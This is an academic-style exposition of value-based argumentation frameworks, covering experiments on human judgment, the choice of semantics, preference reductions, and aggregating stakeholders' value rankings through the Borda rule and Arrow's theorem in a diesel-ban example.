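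Part of this gap may come from the question's wording. The theory predicts that people who rank evidence above legality will accept both arguments, because they disregard B's attack on A but have no reason to reject B. Of the nine participants who recognised the intended values and ranked them this way, eight chose only A and one chose both. However, participants were asked to name the "winner", and someone who thinks an objection is sound but outweighed could naturally answer "only A". In Bench-Capon and colleagues' terms, A is then the only effective argument, so the eight chose the argument that should guide the decision.

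That explanation does not cover the participants who thought evidence and legality equally important. For them B's attack succeeds, so they should have chosen B. But among those who picked a single argument, nine picked A and five picked B.

The fourth experiment added another argument and presented two versions of the case. The illegal evidence would convict X in one and acquit him in the other. Again, no other argument attacked the one about illegality, yet only 39% and 38% of participants accepted it in the two versions. About two thirds of those who ranked evidence above legality did not accept it.

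The researchers also compared the theory's predictions with those of a much simpler rule, under which people accept the arguments that promote their preferred value and ignore attacks.

| Experiment | Correct predictions, VAF | Correct predictions, preferred value only |
|---|---|---|
| 1: insulin | 69.6% | 71.9% |
| 2: insulin, revised questions | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| 3: illegal evidence | 49.1% | 59.8% |

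The simple rule did not win every time, but it did well for a rule that ignores the whole graph. The study links this to logician Dov Gabbay's remark that politicians criticised by the Church should find another bishop to support them. The advice also fits VAFs, where only another argument from the same value can defeat an argument from the value a person ranks first.

The insulin experiments show how hard it is to tell a failure of the theory from a mistake in the graph. They used a four-argument version that Bench-Capon drew in 2003, with Martina in Hal's place. In that graph, nothing attacks the argument that Martina need not replace the insulin if she is too poor, so it should be objectively accepted. Only 1% of participants accepted it in the first experiment and 4% in the second. When the second experiment asked whether an important argument was missing, 19 people wrote something, and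 11 of them objected to the poverty argument or supported replacing the insulin. Several said that Carla's life might be in danger. Bench-Capon's six-argument graph includes that objection, and there the poverty argument is indefensible, as the participants thought.

These results count against VAFs as a description of how people argue, though a few scenarios and a few hundred students can't settle much. The study does not present them as refuting the theory as a norm for how people should argue, since people often depart from sound reasoning. Bench-Capon and Dunne also had a norm in mind. They link objective acceptance to Perelman's universal audience, whose agreement he called a matter "not of fact, but of right".

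However, the norm is less secure than ordinary logic because, according to the study, researchers based these semantics largely on their own intuitions about a handful of examples. When many people reject an unattacked argument, there is good reason to check whether the graph is missing an argument or whether an attack should run both ways. If A and B in the third experiment attacked each other, neither would be objectively accepted, and most of the answers would look sensible.

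Stakeholders who accept the graph are committed to whatever is objectively accepted in it, and one can use that commitment to argue with them. But objective acceptance isn't evidence that they already agree. An official who told the participants in the third experiment that B was common ground would have been wrong about more than half of them.

### Measuring partial agreement

When few arguments pass these tests, it may still help to know how far apart people are. *Disagree and Commit* measures this by comparing a proposed set of arguments with the set each person accepts. A person's satisfaction is the share of arguments that are in both sets or in neither. The degree of *minimal agreement* is the highest satisfaction any proposal can give the least satisfied person. The *mean* and *median* degrees are the highest mean and median satisfaction any proposal can reach.

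The paper's example has four arguments, each with its own value. Arguments a and b attack each other, c attacks b, and d attacks c. Three people have each compared only one pair of values. The table shows how well the proposal {a, d} suits them.

| Person | Value preferred | Accepts | Satisfaction with {a, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a's over b's | a, d | 4/4 |
| 2 | b's over a's | b, d | 2/4 |
| 3 | c's over d's | a, c, d | 3/4 |

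The mean and the median are both 3/4, and no proposal scores higher on either. Minimal agreement is 1/2. Persons 2 and 3 disagree about three arguments, so any proposal must go against one of them on at least two of the three. The only argument all three persons accept is d, which no argument attacks.

The same method can show which value causes the disagreement. Deleting every preference that involves b's value raises minimal agreement from 1/2 to 3/4. Some of that rise occurs because, without their preferences, persons 1 and 2 each have two acceptable sets, {a, d} and {b, d}, and the measure counts only the one closer to the proposal.

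A proposal's score also doesn't show whether anyone could act on it. In the tax dispute, one person accepts only the argument for raising the tax and the other accepts only the argument against. A proposal containing both arguments matches each person on one of the two, so minimal agreement is 1/2 even though they disagree about both. The proposal is useless as a policy, because the government cannot both raise the tax and not raise it. The definition allows any set of arguments as a proposal, even if they attack each other. A group that wants to act on the result would therefore have to check separately that somebody could coherently hold the best-scoring proposal.

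## How much does the answer depend on the choice of semantics?

If the ranking of values is strict and no cycle lies within a single value, the defeat graph has no cycles, so the choice of semantics makes no difference. If the ranking has gaps or ties, cycles can remain, and different semantics treat them differently.

Even with a strict ranking of values, the result can depend on how the framework treats an attack on an argument whose value ranks higher than the attacker's. Bench-Capon's rule deletes the attack. Other researchers have proposed reversing it, keeping it, or keeping it and adding its reverse. The same graph and ranking can therefore give four different results.

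### The city example without a ranking

If the council thinks sustainability, economics and traffic are equally important, all six attacks succeed and the result is the same as in Dung's framework. Grounded and preferred semantics accept only f, and there is no stable extension, because the cycle of a, d and b remains.

*CF2 semantics* does give answers in such a cycle. As Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, describe it, the procedure works through the graph one component at a time:

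1. Divide the graph into components. Two arguments belong to the same component if one can follow attacks from each of them to the other. An argument that lies on no cycle is a component by itself.
2. Take a component that no other component attacks, and choose a conflict-free set in it to which one can't add another argument without creating a conflict.
3. Remove that component, along with every argument elsewhere that the chosen arguments attack. Then start again with whatever is left.

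In the city example, f is a component by itself, so CF2 accepts it and removes c. The next component is the cycle of a, d and b, and CF2 allows any one of the three to be chosen. Choosing a removes e, while choosing b or d allows e to be accepted.

| Method | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Grounded, no ranking | {f} |
| Preferred, no ranking | {f} |
| Stable, no ranking | no extension |
| CF2, no ranking | {a, f}, {b, e, f} or {d, e, f} |
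| Any of these semantics, strict ranking | {b, c, e, f}, {b, d, e, f} or {a, d, e, f}, depending on the ranking |

Argument e is in every set in the last row, but without a ranking, grounded semantics leaves it undecided because its attacker, a, is also undecided. CF2 does a little better, accepting e in two of its three extensions. No one with a strict ranking would hold the third, {a, f}, since the only ranking that accepts a also accepts e.

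A council that has no ranking should therefore say why. If it considers the three values equal, all the attacks should succeed and it has to choose a semantics. If it has a ranking that it hasn't disclosed or worked out yet, one can compute the result under every strict ranking and keep the arguments accepted in all of them, which here are e and f. Software that records both situations as an empty ranking would accept only f in either case.

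CF2 returns extra answers because it does not require a set to defend its members. The extension {a, f} contains a even though b attacks a and nothing in the set attacks b. In a cycle of three arguments, no extension can be both admissible and as large as possible without conflict, because an admissible set contains none of the three and a set that large contains one. Stable semantics requires both properties, so it returns no extension.

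### A dilemma within one value

The semantics also differ when two arguments for the same value attack each other, as with Trevor and Katie's two proposals for avoiding boredom on the way to Paris. For those two arguments alone, grounded semantics accepts neither, while preferred, stable and CF2 semantics each give two extensions, one for the train and one for the plane.

Neither kind of result is enough for Trevor and Katie to decide what to do. With grounded semantics they need a default for when nothing is accepted, and with preferred semantics they need a tie-breaker. In a public dispute the default is often to leave things as they are, which favors whoever benefits from the current arrangement. A tie-breaker, even a coin toss, may be fairer.

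### Four ways to apply a ranking

Suppose A attacks B, B does not attack A, and B's value ranks higher than A's. Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, compare four rules for handling this conflict between attack and ranking. They call the rules *reductions* because each one reduces a graph with preferences to an ordinary Dung framework.

| Reduction | What happens to the attack | What one accepts |
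|---|---|---|
| Delete | It disappears | A and B |
| Reverse | B attacks A instead | B |
| Keep | It stays as it is | A |
| Combine | It stays, and B also attacks A | grounded: nothing; preferred: {A} or {B} |

In the city example, f attacks c, and one can read f as the objection that following c would bring extra traffic. Suppose the council ranks economics above traffic. If it deletes the attack, it accepts both arguments and follows c despite the traffic. If it reverses the attack, c defeats f, and the council rejects the objection. If it keeps the attack, f defeats c, however the council ranks traffic. If it keeps the attack and also adds the reverse, it must choose between c and f, and the ranking doesn't help it choose.

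The reductions differ only for one-way attacks. If A and B attack each other, all four remove the attack by the lower-ranked argument and keep the other. But all six attacks in the city example are one-way, and two of them, d's attack on b and f's attack on c, conflict with the ranking S > E > T.

| Reduction | Attacks after applying S > E > T | Grounded | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | the original six without d on b and f on c | {b, c, e, f} | {b, c, e, f} |
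| Reverse | as for deletion, plus b on d and c on f | {b, c, e} | {b, c, e} |
| Keep | the original six | {f} | {f} |
| Combine | the original six, plus b on d and c on f | empty | {b, c, e} and {b, e, f} |

The ranking is strict and no cycle lies within one value, so the conditions of the uniqueness theorem hold. But the theorem guarantees a single answer only for deletion and reversal, because only these leave no attack from a lower value to a higher one. If the attacks are kept, the ranking has no effect in this example, and the council accepts only f under all six rankings.

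The choice of reduction also affects which conclusions the council accepts under every ranking. With deletion, these are e and f. With reversal, only e qualifies, because the council accepts b, c and e under the three rankings that put economics above traffic, b, e and f under the two that put economics last, and d, e and f under T > E > S. If the council keeps the attacks, it accepts only f under every ranking. If it combines the rules and uses grounded semantics, it accepts no conclusion under every ranking.

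Bench-Capon's best-known result depends on deletion in the same way. When failed attacks are deleted, everyone accepts the blue argument in his cycle of two red arguments and one blue one. With reversal, someone who ranks red first accepts only the first red argument, because the blue argument's failed attack on it now runs the other way. Someone who ranks blue first accepts only the blue argument, so the two people no longer accept any argument in common.

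Reversal can also produce reasons that make no sense. In the case of Hal and Carla, the argument that Hal must compensate Carla attacks the argument that taking her insulin endangers her life. For someone who puts life first, reversal makes the second argument attack the first, so the danger to Carla's life defeats Hal's duty to compensate her. But that danger, which may be a good reason not to take the insulin, is hardly a reason for Hal to leave it unpaid.

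Another strange effect of reversal is that someone could defeat an argument just by adding a more highly valued one for it to attack. Before anyone adds c, nothing attacks f and the council accepts it. If someone then adds c, which f attacks, and the council ranks economics above traffic, reversal makes c defeat f.

Kaci and colleagues illustrate a related objection with a parent who says that a child can't watch television on a weekday evening because he has classes. The child answers that the classes have been cancelled. If the parent's argument ranks higher, reversal lets it defeat the child's, even though the parent should have to find a new reason. A VAF avoids this problem if it assigns factual arguments, such as the child's, to the value of truth and ranks truth highest. The child's attack is then consistent with the ranking, so it succeeds under all four reductions.

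### Can someone accept both sides of an attack?

Deletion is the most common reduction, according to *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022). ASPIC+, a formalism for building arguments from premises and rules, uses it. Critics of deletion object that it lets someone accept two arguments even when one attacks the other.

Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, argue that this defeats the purpose of an extension, which is supposed to be a coherent point of view. Their main example starts with three statements that can't all be true: x, not-y, and "if x then y". The most certain of these is x. For example, x could be "it rained last night" and y "the ground is wet". One argument supports x directly. Another is that the ground is dry and rain would have made it wet, so it didn't rain. The second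 argument attacks the first, but the first doesn't attack the second, because its only premise is x, and x alone doesn't contradict either of the second argument's premises.

Since x is more certain than the other two statements, the first argument is preferred and the attack on it is deleted. The resulting graph has a stable extension that contains both arguments, so the reasoner accepts both that it rained and that it did not. Without preferences, the same method gives only consistent results. Amgoud and Vesic conclude that deleting the attack loses the information that the two arguments conflict. They propose keeping the attacks and using the preferences to compare whole sets of arguments.

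They present Bench-Capon's framework as a special case of the model they criticise, and the city example supports their view. Under a strict ranking, every verdict in that example contains at least one argument that attacks another: f attacks c in {b, c, e, f}, d attacks b in {b, d, e, f}, and a attacks both d and e in {a, d, e, f}.

Bench-Capon had defended such results before this criticism appeared. He argued that someone in the tax dispute who wants more equality can accept that rewarding enterprise is right, "but not at the expense of equality". Bench-Capon and Atkinson make the same point about the trip to Paris. Katie can conclude that the train is the better choice because it is more pleasant, even though the plane is quicker. She doesn't contradict herself, because she is weighing two sound reasons for acting, whereas two contradictory beliefs about the weather can't both be right.

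The distinction is convincing, but VAFs capture it only partly. If the arguments for the train and the plane attack each other, as arguments for incompatible actions should, the train argument defeats the plane argument under Katie's ranking. Her accepted set then omits the reason she was supposed to acknowledge. She can accept both arguments only if the attack runs one way. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, write this condition into the definition of a conflict-free set. A set may contain an argument and its attacker if the attack is one-way and the set also contains an argument stating the preference that cancels the attack. This usefully records why someone tolerated the conflict.

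The contradiction about the rain doesn't arise in a VAF where all factual arguments carry the value truth, because no ranking can cancel an attack between arguments that share a value. A case like Sarah's holiday and car can still go wrong if the modeller draws only one of the two attacks. Deletion therefore seems right for a VAF, provided that modellers choose correctly between one-way and mutual attacks. A wrong choice won't show up as an error in the calculation.

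An outsider can sometimes tell from a verdict which reduction produced it. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, start with a graph and a verdict and ask whether any ordering of the arguments could have led from one to the other. For reversal, three conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- No accepted argument attacks, or is under attack from, another accepted argument or an undecided one.
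- Every rejected argument attacks an accepted argument or is under attack from one.
- Every connected group of undecided arguments contains a cycle.

All the city's verdicts under deletion violate the first condition, so an auditor who saw one would know that the council had not used reversal, whatever its priorities were.

### Choosing the rules in advance

Researchers used to compare semantics by trying them on examples and asking which results looked right. In *On principle-based evaluation of extension-based argumentation semantics*, Baroni and Giacomin (2007) thought this inadequate as the number of semantics grew. They proposed general criteria instead, so that one could check which semantics always satisfy each criterion. In *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, van der Torre and Vesic (2017) extended the comparison to 15 semantics and 27 principles. They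 liken the method to voting theory, where Kenneth Arrow studied voting rules through the conditions one might want them to meet.

For stakeholders, the attraction is that they can discuss the principles before they know whom the choice will favour. Some of the results bear directly on predictability:

| Requirement | Grounded | Preferred | Stable | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is always at least one extension | yes | yes | no | yes |
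| There is never more than one | yes | no | no | no |
| Each extension defends its members | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Arguments that attack nothing in a group can't affect it | yes | yes | no | yes |
| If extensions disagree about an argument, another leaves it undecided | yes | no | no | no |

The fourth requirement is *directionality*. If nothing outside a group of arguments attacks it, the group's verdict must be the same as if the rest of the graph did not exist. Stable semantics fails this test in the unranked city example. Nothing attacks f, so anyone considering it alone would accept it, but the unresolved cycle of a, d and b leaves the whole graph without an extension. A resident with an unanswered argument about traffic would get no verdict because of a dispute about something else.

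Preferred semantics fails the fifth requirement, *allowing abstention*. When two arguments attack each other, it gives two extensions, each accepting one argument and rejecting the other, and none that leaves both undecided. Grounded semantics meets the requirement because it gives only one extension, so no argument can be accepted in one extension and rejected in another.

Cramer and van der Torre add a principle that would interest an auditor. If every extension attacks a certain argument, deleting that argument should leave the result unchanged, since no party to the debate would have defended it. Preferred semantics violates this principle. Suppose a and c attack each other, a attacks b, and b attacks c. The only preferred extension is {a}, which attacks b. If a clerk removes b from the record because it lost, b no longer attacks c, and both {a} and {c} are preferred extensions. Stable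 and CF2 semantics also violate the principle, but grounded semantics satisfies it.

Kaci and colleagues apply the same approach to the four reductions, testing them against six principles. One is that no extension may contain both an argument and its attacker, which every reduction except deletion satisfies. Another is *extension growth*, which requires that if an argument is in every extension, adding more preferences does not remove it. This would be very useful to a council that decides its priorities one comparison at a time, because residents could treat each accepted argument as settled.

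Reversal and the combined rule fail extension growth under all the standard semantics. Keeping the attacks satisfies it under grounded and stable semantics. Kaci and colleagues list deletion as also satisfying it under grounded semantics, but the city example is a counterexample. A council that ranks sustainability first but hasn't compared economics and traffic accepts b, d, e and f. If it then decides that economics matters more than traffic, f no longer defeats c, which defeats d, so the council has to give up d.

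Someone who insists on both principles should therefore keep the attacks and use grounded semantics, which is among the combinations that Kaci and colleagues suggest. The drawback is that the ranking then affects only mutual attacks. The city example has none, so the accepted set is the same under every ranking, and a council using this rule would have no reason to ask residents to rank the three values.

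Another option is to leave the graph unchanged, compute its extensions, and use the preferences only to choose among them. This never produces a set with an internal conflict, but adding a preference can make the outcome less definite. In one of Kaci and colleagues' examples, four arguments attack one another in a circle, giving the extensions {a, c} and {b, d}. A preference for a over d selects {a, c}, but adding a preference for b over a ties the two extensions again.

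Preferences can also increase the number of rival answers when they change the attacks. One example with seven arguments has a single preferred extension without preferences. Adding one preference produces three under deletion or reversal and four under the combined rule. This can't happen when a strict ranking of values removes every cycle, but it can while the council is still making its comparisons.

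People still have to decide which principles they care about, and the list keeps growing. Rienstra, Sakama and colleagues (2020), in *A Principle-based Robustness Analysis of Admissibility-based Argumentation Semantics*, added principles about what happens when someone adds or removes one attack, and Soto (2025) drew more from games in which two players take turns to attack and defend an argument. No semantics that always returns an extension can meet every reasonable demand, as the cycle of three shows. Still, people can agree more easily on "a separate dispute should not affect ours" than on a definition of CF2, and a group that chooses its principles early will have less reason to suspect that someone chose the semantics to get a particular result.

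For most groups of stakeholders, grounded semantics looks like the safest default. It always gives exactly one answer and meets all the requirements in the table. However, it may decide very little. If the ranking is incomplete, the remedy is to run grounded semantics under every strict ranking that fits what people have agreed, which recovers e in the city example.

### Which semantics matches human judgment?

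Another way to choose a semantics is to ask which one people seem to follow. Cramer and van der Torre review the main experiments. The first, from Iyad Rahwan and colleagues in 2010, were two studies of *reinstatement*, in which an argument becomes acceptable again because another argument defeats its attacker.

In simple reinstatement, A attacks B and B attacks C, so accepting A makes C acceptable. In floating reinstatement, two arguments attack each other and both attack B, which attacks C. Accepting either of the two rules out B, so preferred semantics accepts C in every extension, while grounded semantics accepts nothing. These studies could not distinguish preferred semantics from CF2, because both give the same answers on the graphs used.

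Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume designed two later studies that could distinguish between them. Participants discussed the arguments in groups, a method known to encourage more rational thinking. The researchers then compared participants' judgments with the predictions of each semantics. They also tested *stage*, *stage2* and *semi-stable* semantics, which are designed to settle as many arguments as possible, and SCF2, a modified version of CF2.

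| Study | Better predictors | Worse predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CF2, SCF2, stage, stage2 | grounded, preferred, complete, semi-stable |
| 2019 | CF2, SCF2, grounded | preferred, semi-stable, stage, stage2 |

The differences between the two groups were significant in both studies, with every p-value below 0.001. In the second study, SCF2 did somewhat better than CF2 and grounded semantics, but that difference was not significant.

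SCF2 corrects a peculiarity of CF2. In a cycle of six arguments, a to f, each attacking the next, CF2 allows someone to accept a and d and reject the rest. That person rejects c even though its sole attacker, b, is not accepted. Such a rejection may be unavoidable in a cycle with an odd number of arguments, but a cycle of six has two sensible solutions, {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}. SCF2 allows only those two. It also ignores arguments that attack themselves.

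These experiments give some support to CF2 and SCF2, which were among the better predictors both times. Preferred semantics was among the worse ones both times, which counts against it as a model of how people judge arguments. Grounded semantics did poorly in the first study and well in the second, while stage and stage2 did the reverse. How well a semantics predicts people's judgments evidently depends on which graphs the researchers choose, so two studies can't establish a general ranking. Cramer helped develop SCF2, so a replication by someone else would be valuable.

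None of these semantics takes values into account, so the results matter for a VAF mainly where a ranking leaves a cycle unresolved. In those cases, a good match with human judgment might make the outcome easier for stakeholders to accept, but not necessarily easier to predict. If CF2 describes how residents think about the unranked city dispute, they will regard {a, f}, {b, e, f} and {d, e, f} as three reasonable positions, and somebody will still have to choose one.

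## How can several stakeholders' rankings be combined into one decision?

If residents rank sustainability, economics and traffic differently, a VAF gives each of them a verdict but has no rule for choosing between the verdicts. To reach a single decision, the council needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several people's rankings, graphs or verdicts into one result.

In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Grzegorz Lisowski, Sylvie Doutre and Umberto Grandi compare two ways to combine stakeholders' views. In the first, people submit their rankings of the values, a rule combines these into a collective ranking, and that ranking determines one defeat graph. In the second, people submit their own defeat graphs and the rule combines those directly, so nobody has to reveal a ranking. Both methods assume that everyone already agrees on the arguments and on the value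 each one promotes, which the paper calls restrictive.

### Three experts and a diesel ban

The paper's example comes from *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017). In it, a city is considering banning diesel cars to reduce air pollution. The arguments promote four values: economic viability (EV), social fairness (SF), environmental responsibility (ER) and infrastructure efficiency (IE).

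| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Diesel cars should be banned | ER | none |
| B: Artisans deserve protection and cannot afford new cars | SF | A |
| C: The city can subsidise electric cars for artisans | SF | B |
| D: Electric cars need too many new charging stations | IE | A |
| E: The city can build charging stations | IE | D |
| F: The city cannot afford any additional costs | EV | C, E, G |
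| G: Health matters more than the economy, so the city should spend what it takes | ER | F |

Without values, the dispute is a stalemate. F and G attack each other, and one can defend either {A, C, E, G}, which includes the ban, or {B, D, F}, which doesn't.

Three experts rank the values, and the *Borda rule* combines their rankings. A value gets one point from each expert for every value that expert ranks below it.

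| Value | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic viability | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Social fairness | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Environmental responsibility | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Infrastructure efficiency | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The collective ranking is therefore EV > SF > ER > IE. Under this ranking, D's attack on A and G's attack on F fail, and the other six attacks succeed. The second route gives the same graph if the panel keeps the attacks that succeed for at least two experts, because D's attack on A succeeds only for expert 1 and G's attack on F succeeds only for expert 3.

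The paper's example stops at the collective graph. Working out which arguments survive, for each expert and for the panel, gives an awkward result:

| | Ranking | Accepted arguments | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | EV > IE > SF > ER | B, D, F | rejected |
| Expert 2 | EV > ER > SF > IE | A, B, D, F | accepted |
| Expert 3 | SF > ER > EV > IE | A, C, E, G | accepted |
| Panel | EV > SF > ER > IE | B, D, F | rejected |

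Two of the three experts accept the ban, but the panel rejects it. The Borda rule does not cause the rejection, since a majority vote on each pair of values produces the same collective ranking. The ban is not a fragile conclusion in this graph either, since it survives under 18 of the 24 strict rankings. It fails only when either fairness or infrastructure ranks below economic viability and above environmental responsibility.

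### The discursive dilemma

The panel rejects the ban because B, the argument about artisans, defeats it. This requires fairness to rank above environmental responsibility, because otherwise B's attack fails. It also requires economic viability to rank above fairness, because otherwise the offer of subsidies (C) stands and defeats B.

| | Fairness above environment? | Economy above fairness? | Does B defeat the ban? |
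|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Expert 2 | no | yes | no |
| Expert 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority supports each comparison, but only expert 1 makes both. Researchers in *judgment aggregation*, the study of how groups can combine their members' opinions on connected questions, call this pattern the *discursive dilemma*. *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, by Caminada and Pigozzi, illustrates it with three European leaders deciding whether to nationalise a failing bank. The leaders agree to do so only if the bank's survival is critical to Europe's financial sector and nationalisation is legal. One doubts the first condition, another doubts the second, and the third accepts both. Each condition therefore has majority support, but two of the three leaders oppose nationalisation.

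Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi liken their two routes to this dilemma. In the diesel example, though, the two routes give the same result, which conflicts with a simple vote on the ban.

Following the simple vote would create a different problem, since the panel could not give a reason that most of its members share. Expert 2 supports the ban because she puts the environment above the artisans' difficulties, but experts 1 and 3 disagree with that ranking. Expert 3 supports it because he thinks the city should pay for subsidies, but experts 1 and 2 disagree with that view. A body that has to publish its reasons may therefore prefer the collective ranking, which at least supplies one coherent justification. It would be sensible to also compute the individual verdicts and reopen the discussion if most of them contradict the collective one.

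The Borda rule can even overrule a conclusion that every panel member accepts. Suppose the panel consists only of expert 2 and a colleague who ranks the values SF > EV > ER > IE. The colleague also accepts the ban, because C survives and defeats B. The Borda totals are 5 for economic viability, 4 for fairness, 3 for the environment and 0 for infrastructure. This gives the same collective ranking as before, so the panel rejects the ban that both members accept. If everyone ranks one value above another, the Borda ranking does too, but it may not preserve a conclusion that people reach through different comparisons.

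This does not affect an objectively accepted argument, which is accepted under every strict ranking, including the collective one. None of the seven arguments in the diesel dispute is objectively accepted, because experts 1 and 3 disagree about all of them.

### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer, but there is a limit to what any rule can do. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved it in 1951 for rules that take several people's rankings and always return a collective ranking. In the version that Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi use, all the rankings are strict, and the theorem concerns three properties:

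- A rule is *unanimous* if, whenever everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does so too.
- It is *independent* if the collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- It is *dictatorial* if there is one person whose ranking is always the collective ranking.

Arrow's theorem says that with three or more options, every rule that is unanimous and independent is dictatorial.

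Majority voting on pairs of values can fail to produce a ranking, even though it satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. Suppose three residents rank the city's values of sustainability (S), economics (E) and traffic (T) as S > E > T, E > T > S and T > S > E. Two of them put sustainability above economics, two put economics above traffic, and two put traffic above sustainability, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

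The Borda rule always produces a ranking if it has a way to break ties, but it isn't independent. Suppose expert 2 swaps her two lowest values, fairness and infrastructure. Fairness drops from 5 points to 4, which ties it with the environment. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi break this tie in favour of the environment, so the collective ranking becomes EV > ER > SF > IE. B's attack on A now fails and the panel accepts the ban. The panel has reversed its order of fairness and the environment even though no expert has changed their own order of the two. An expert who knew the others' rankings could exploit this by misreporting her own.

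### When the same graphs lead to different decisions

Expert 2's swap also leaves her defeat graph unchanged, because no argument about fairness attacks one about infrastructure, or the reverse. She accepts the same arguments for the same reasons. Two panels whose members see the dispute identically could therefore reach opposite decisions because a member ranks two values differently, even though no attack depends on that ranking.

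The paper calls a rule *interpretation independent* if this never happens, and proves that a rule has this property exactly when it is independent in Arrow's sense. Whether an attack between arguments with different values succeeds for a person shows how that person orders the two values, since it succeeds only if the attacker's value ranks higher. An independent rule uses only these individual orderings to decide whether the attack succeeds collectively. Conversely, if a rule is not independent, the collective order of two values can change although nobody has reordered them. In a framework with one argument for each value, where the only attacks run both ways between the arguments for those two values, the members' graphs then stay the same but the collective graph changes.

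Together with Arrow's theorem, this means that with three or more values, a unanimous rule that gives the same result for the same graphs in every framework must be dictatorial. A particular dispute is still safe if every pair of values has at least one attack between them, because each defeat graph then fits only one strict ranking and no hidden comparison can influence the result. The diesel dispute fails this condition for only one pair, and a fairness objection to the charging stations would have met it.

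The other exception is a dispute with at most two values. If an attack connects the two values, each graph shows the ranking that produced it; otherwise, all the graphs are the same.

Two-value disputes avoid the discursive dilemma as well. There are only two strict rankings, so everyone who shares a ranking also shares a verdict, and a majority vote on the ranking gives the verdict that most people hold. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply either, since it requires three or more options. If, as Bench-Capon expected, two values are often enough to describe a dispute fairly, combining stakeholders' rankings will often be almost trivial. However, modellers will be tempted to force a four-value dispute into two values.

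### Voting on the attacks

The second route, by contrast, depends only on the graphs, but the collective graph may not correspond to any ranking of the values.

A *quota rule* keeps an attack if at least a fixed share of the people include it in their graphs. Majority voting is the best-known example. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi prove that every quota rule can return a graph that no strict ranking could have produced. A three-person version of their proof uses three arguments, each with a different value, where a1 attacks a2, a2 attacks a3 and a3 attacks a1.

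| Person | Ranking | The only attack that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v1 > v3 > v2 | a1 on a2 |
| 2 | v2 > v1 > v3 | a2 on a3 |
| 3 | v3 > v2 > v1 | a3 on a1 |

Each attack has one supporter out of three, so a majority vote deletes them all, and the group accepts three arguments that attack one another in a circle. No ranking could justify this, because it would have to place v2 above v1, v3 above v2 and v1 above v3. A smaller quota doesn't prevent the problem, which recurs in a longer circle with more people, where each of n attacks has the support of one person in n. Keeping every attack that has at least one supporter also fails, because the whole circle survives, and no strict ranking allows that.

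Quota rules are the only graph rules that treat people equally, decide each attack separately, and never drop an attack because it has gained support. No quota rule always returns a justifiable graph, so any graph rule that does must lack at least one of these properties.

The paper shows that Arrow's theorem still applies when the inputs are restricted to *justifiable* ones, meaning graphs that all come from one VAF under different rankings. Suppose there are three values with one argument each, and every argument attacks the other two. A strict ranking turns each mutual attack into a one-way attack by the argument with the higher-ranked value, so the graph reveals the complete ranking. A rule that combines such graphs and always returns another of the same kind therefore in effect combines rankings. If the rule is unanimous and independent for attacks, it is also unanimous and independent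 for rankings, so by Arrow's theorem it is dictatorial.

In this proof's framework, every pair of values conflicts directly. That condition protects the first route from hidden comparisons, but it doesn't help here.

Some reasonable rules always return a justifiable graph. A *representative-voter* rule adopts one of the submitted graphs, for example the one that differs least from the others. It need not be a dictatorship, because the person it selects can change with the input. But it may still leave the decision unsettled, as the diesel panel shows. The graphs of experts 1 and 2 differ from each other in two attacks, and each differs from expert 3's in four. Experts 1 and 2 are therefore equally representative, but they disagree about the ban.

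### Recovering rankings from the graphs

Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi propose a third route that combines the other two. People submit only their defeat graphs. The procedure then finds, for each graph, a ranking that could have produced it, combines these rankings with a rule such as Borda's, and applies the result to the original VAF. The collective graph is always justifiable, because a ranking produced it. If the rule for combining rankings is unanimous or treats people equally, the whole procedure has the same property.

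The drawback is that a graph may fit several rankings, so someone has to fix in advance which one the procedure will choose. In the diesel example, expert 3's graph fits one ranking, while those of experts 1 and 2 each fit two, which differ in the order of fairness and infrastructure. Under three of the four resulting combinations, the Borda rule rejects the ban. Under the fourth, fairness and the environment tie, and the ban is accepted because the tie-break favours the environment. The choice among rankings, a technical setting that stakeholders are unlikely to notice, can therefore decide the outcome.

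The result also depends on which VAF the procedure assumes, since different assignments of values to arguments can produce the same graphs. With four or more values, the procedure can avoid this dependence only if the rule for combining rankings is dictatorial or violates unanimity. The paper concludes that building a justifiable collective graph requires taking the underlying VAF into account.

Asking people for complete rankings is probably more predictable than inferring them. If people can't or won't provide them, the group should publish its method for filling the gaps before anyone submits a graph. It can also run the calculation for every possible way of filling them and report whether the decision changes.

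### Voting on the verdicts

A group can also combine people's verdicts on the arguments instead of their rankings or graphs. Researchers usually assume that everyone looks at the same graph and labels each argument IN, OUT or undecided, following the labelling rules from the city example.

The obvious method is to give each argument the label that most people chose. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) calls this the argument-wise plurality rule and introduces it with an example about three detectives. Two pieces of evidence attack each other, one placing a suspect at the crime scene and the other placing him at a party. The crime-scene evidence also attacks the presumption of innocence. One detective believes the party evidence and presumes the suspect innocent, while the other two believe the crime-scene evidence. The result is coherent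 because the label of the crime-scene evidence determines the other two, so the same majority decides all three.

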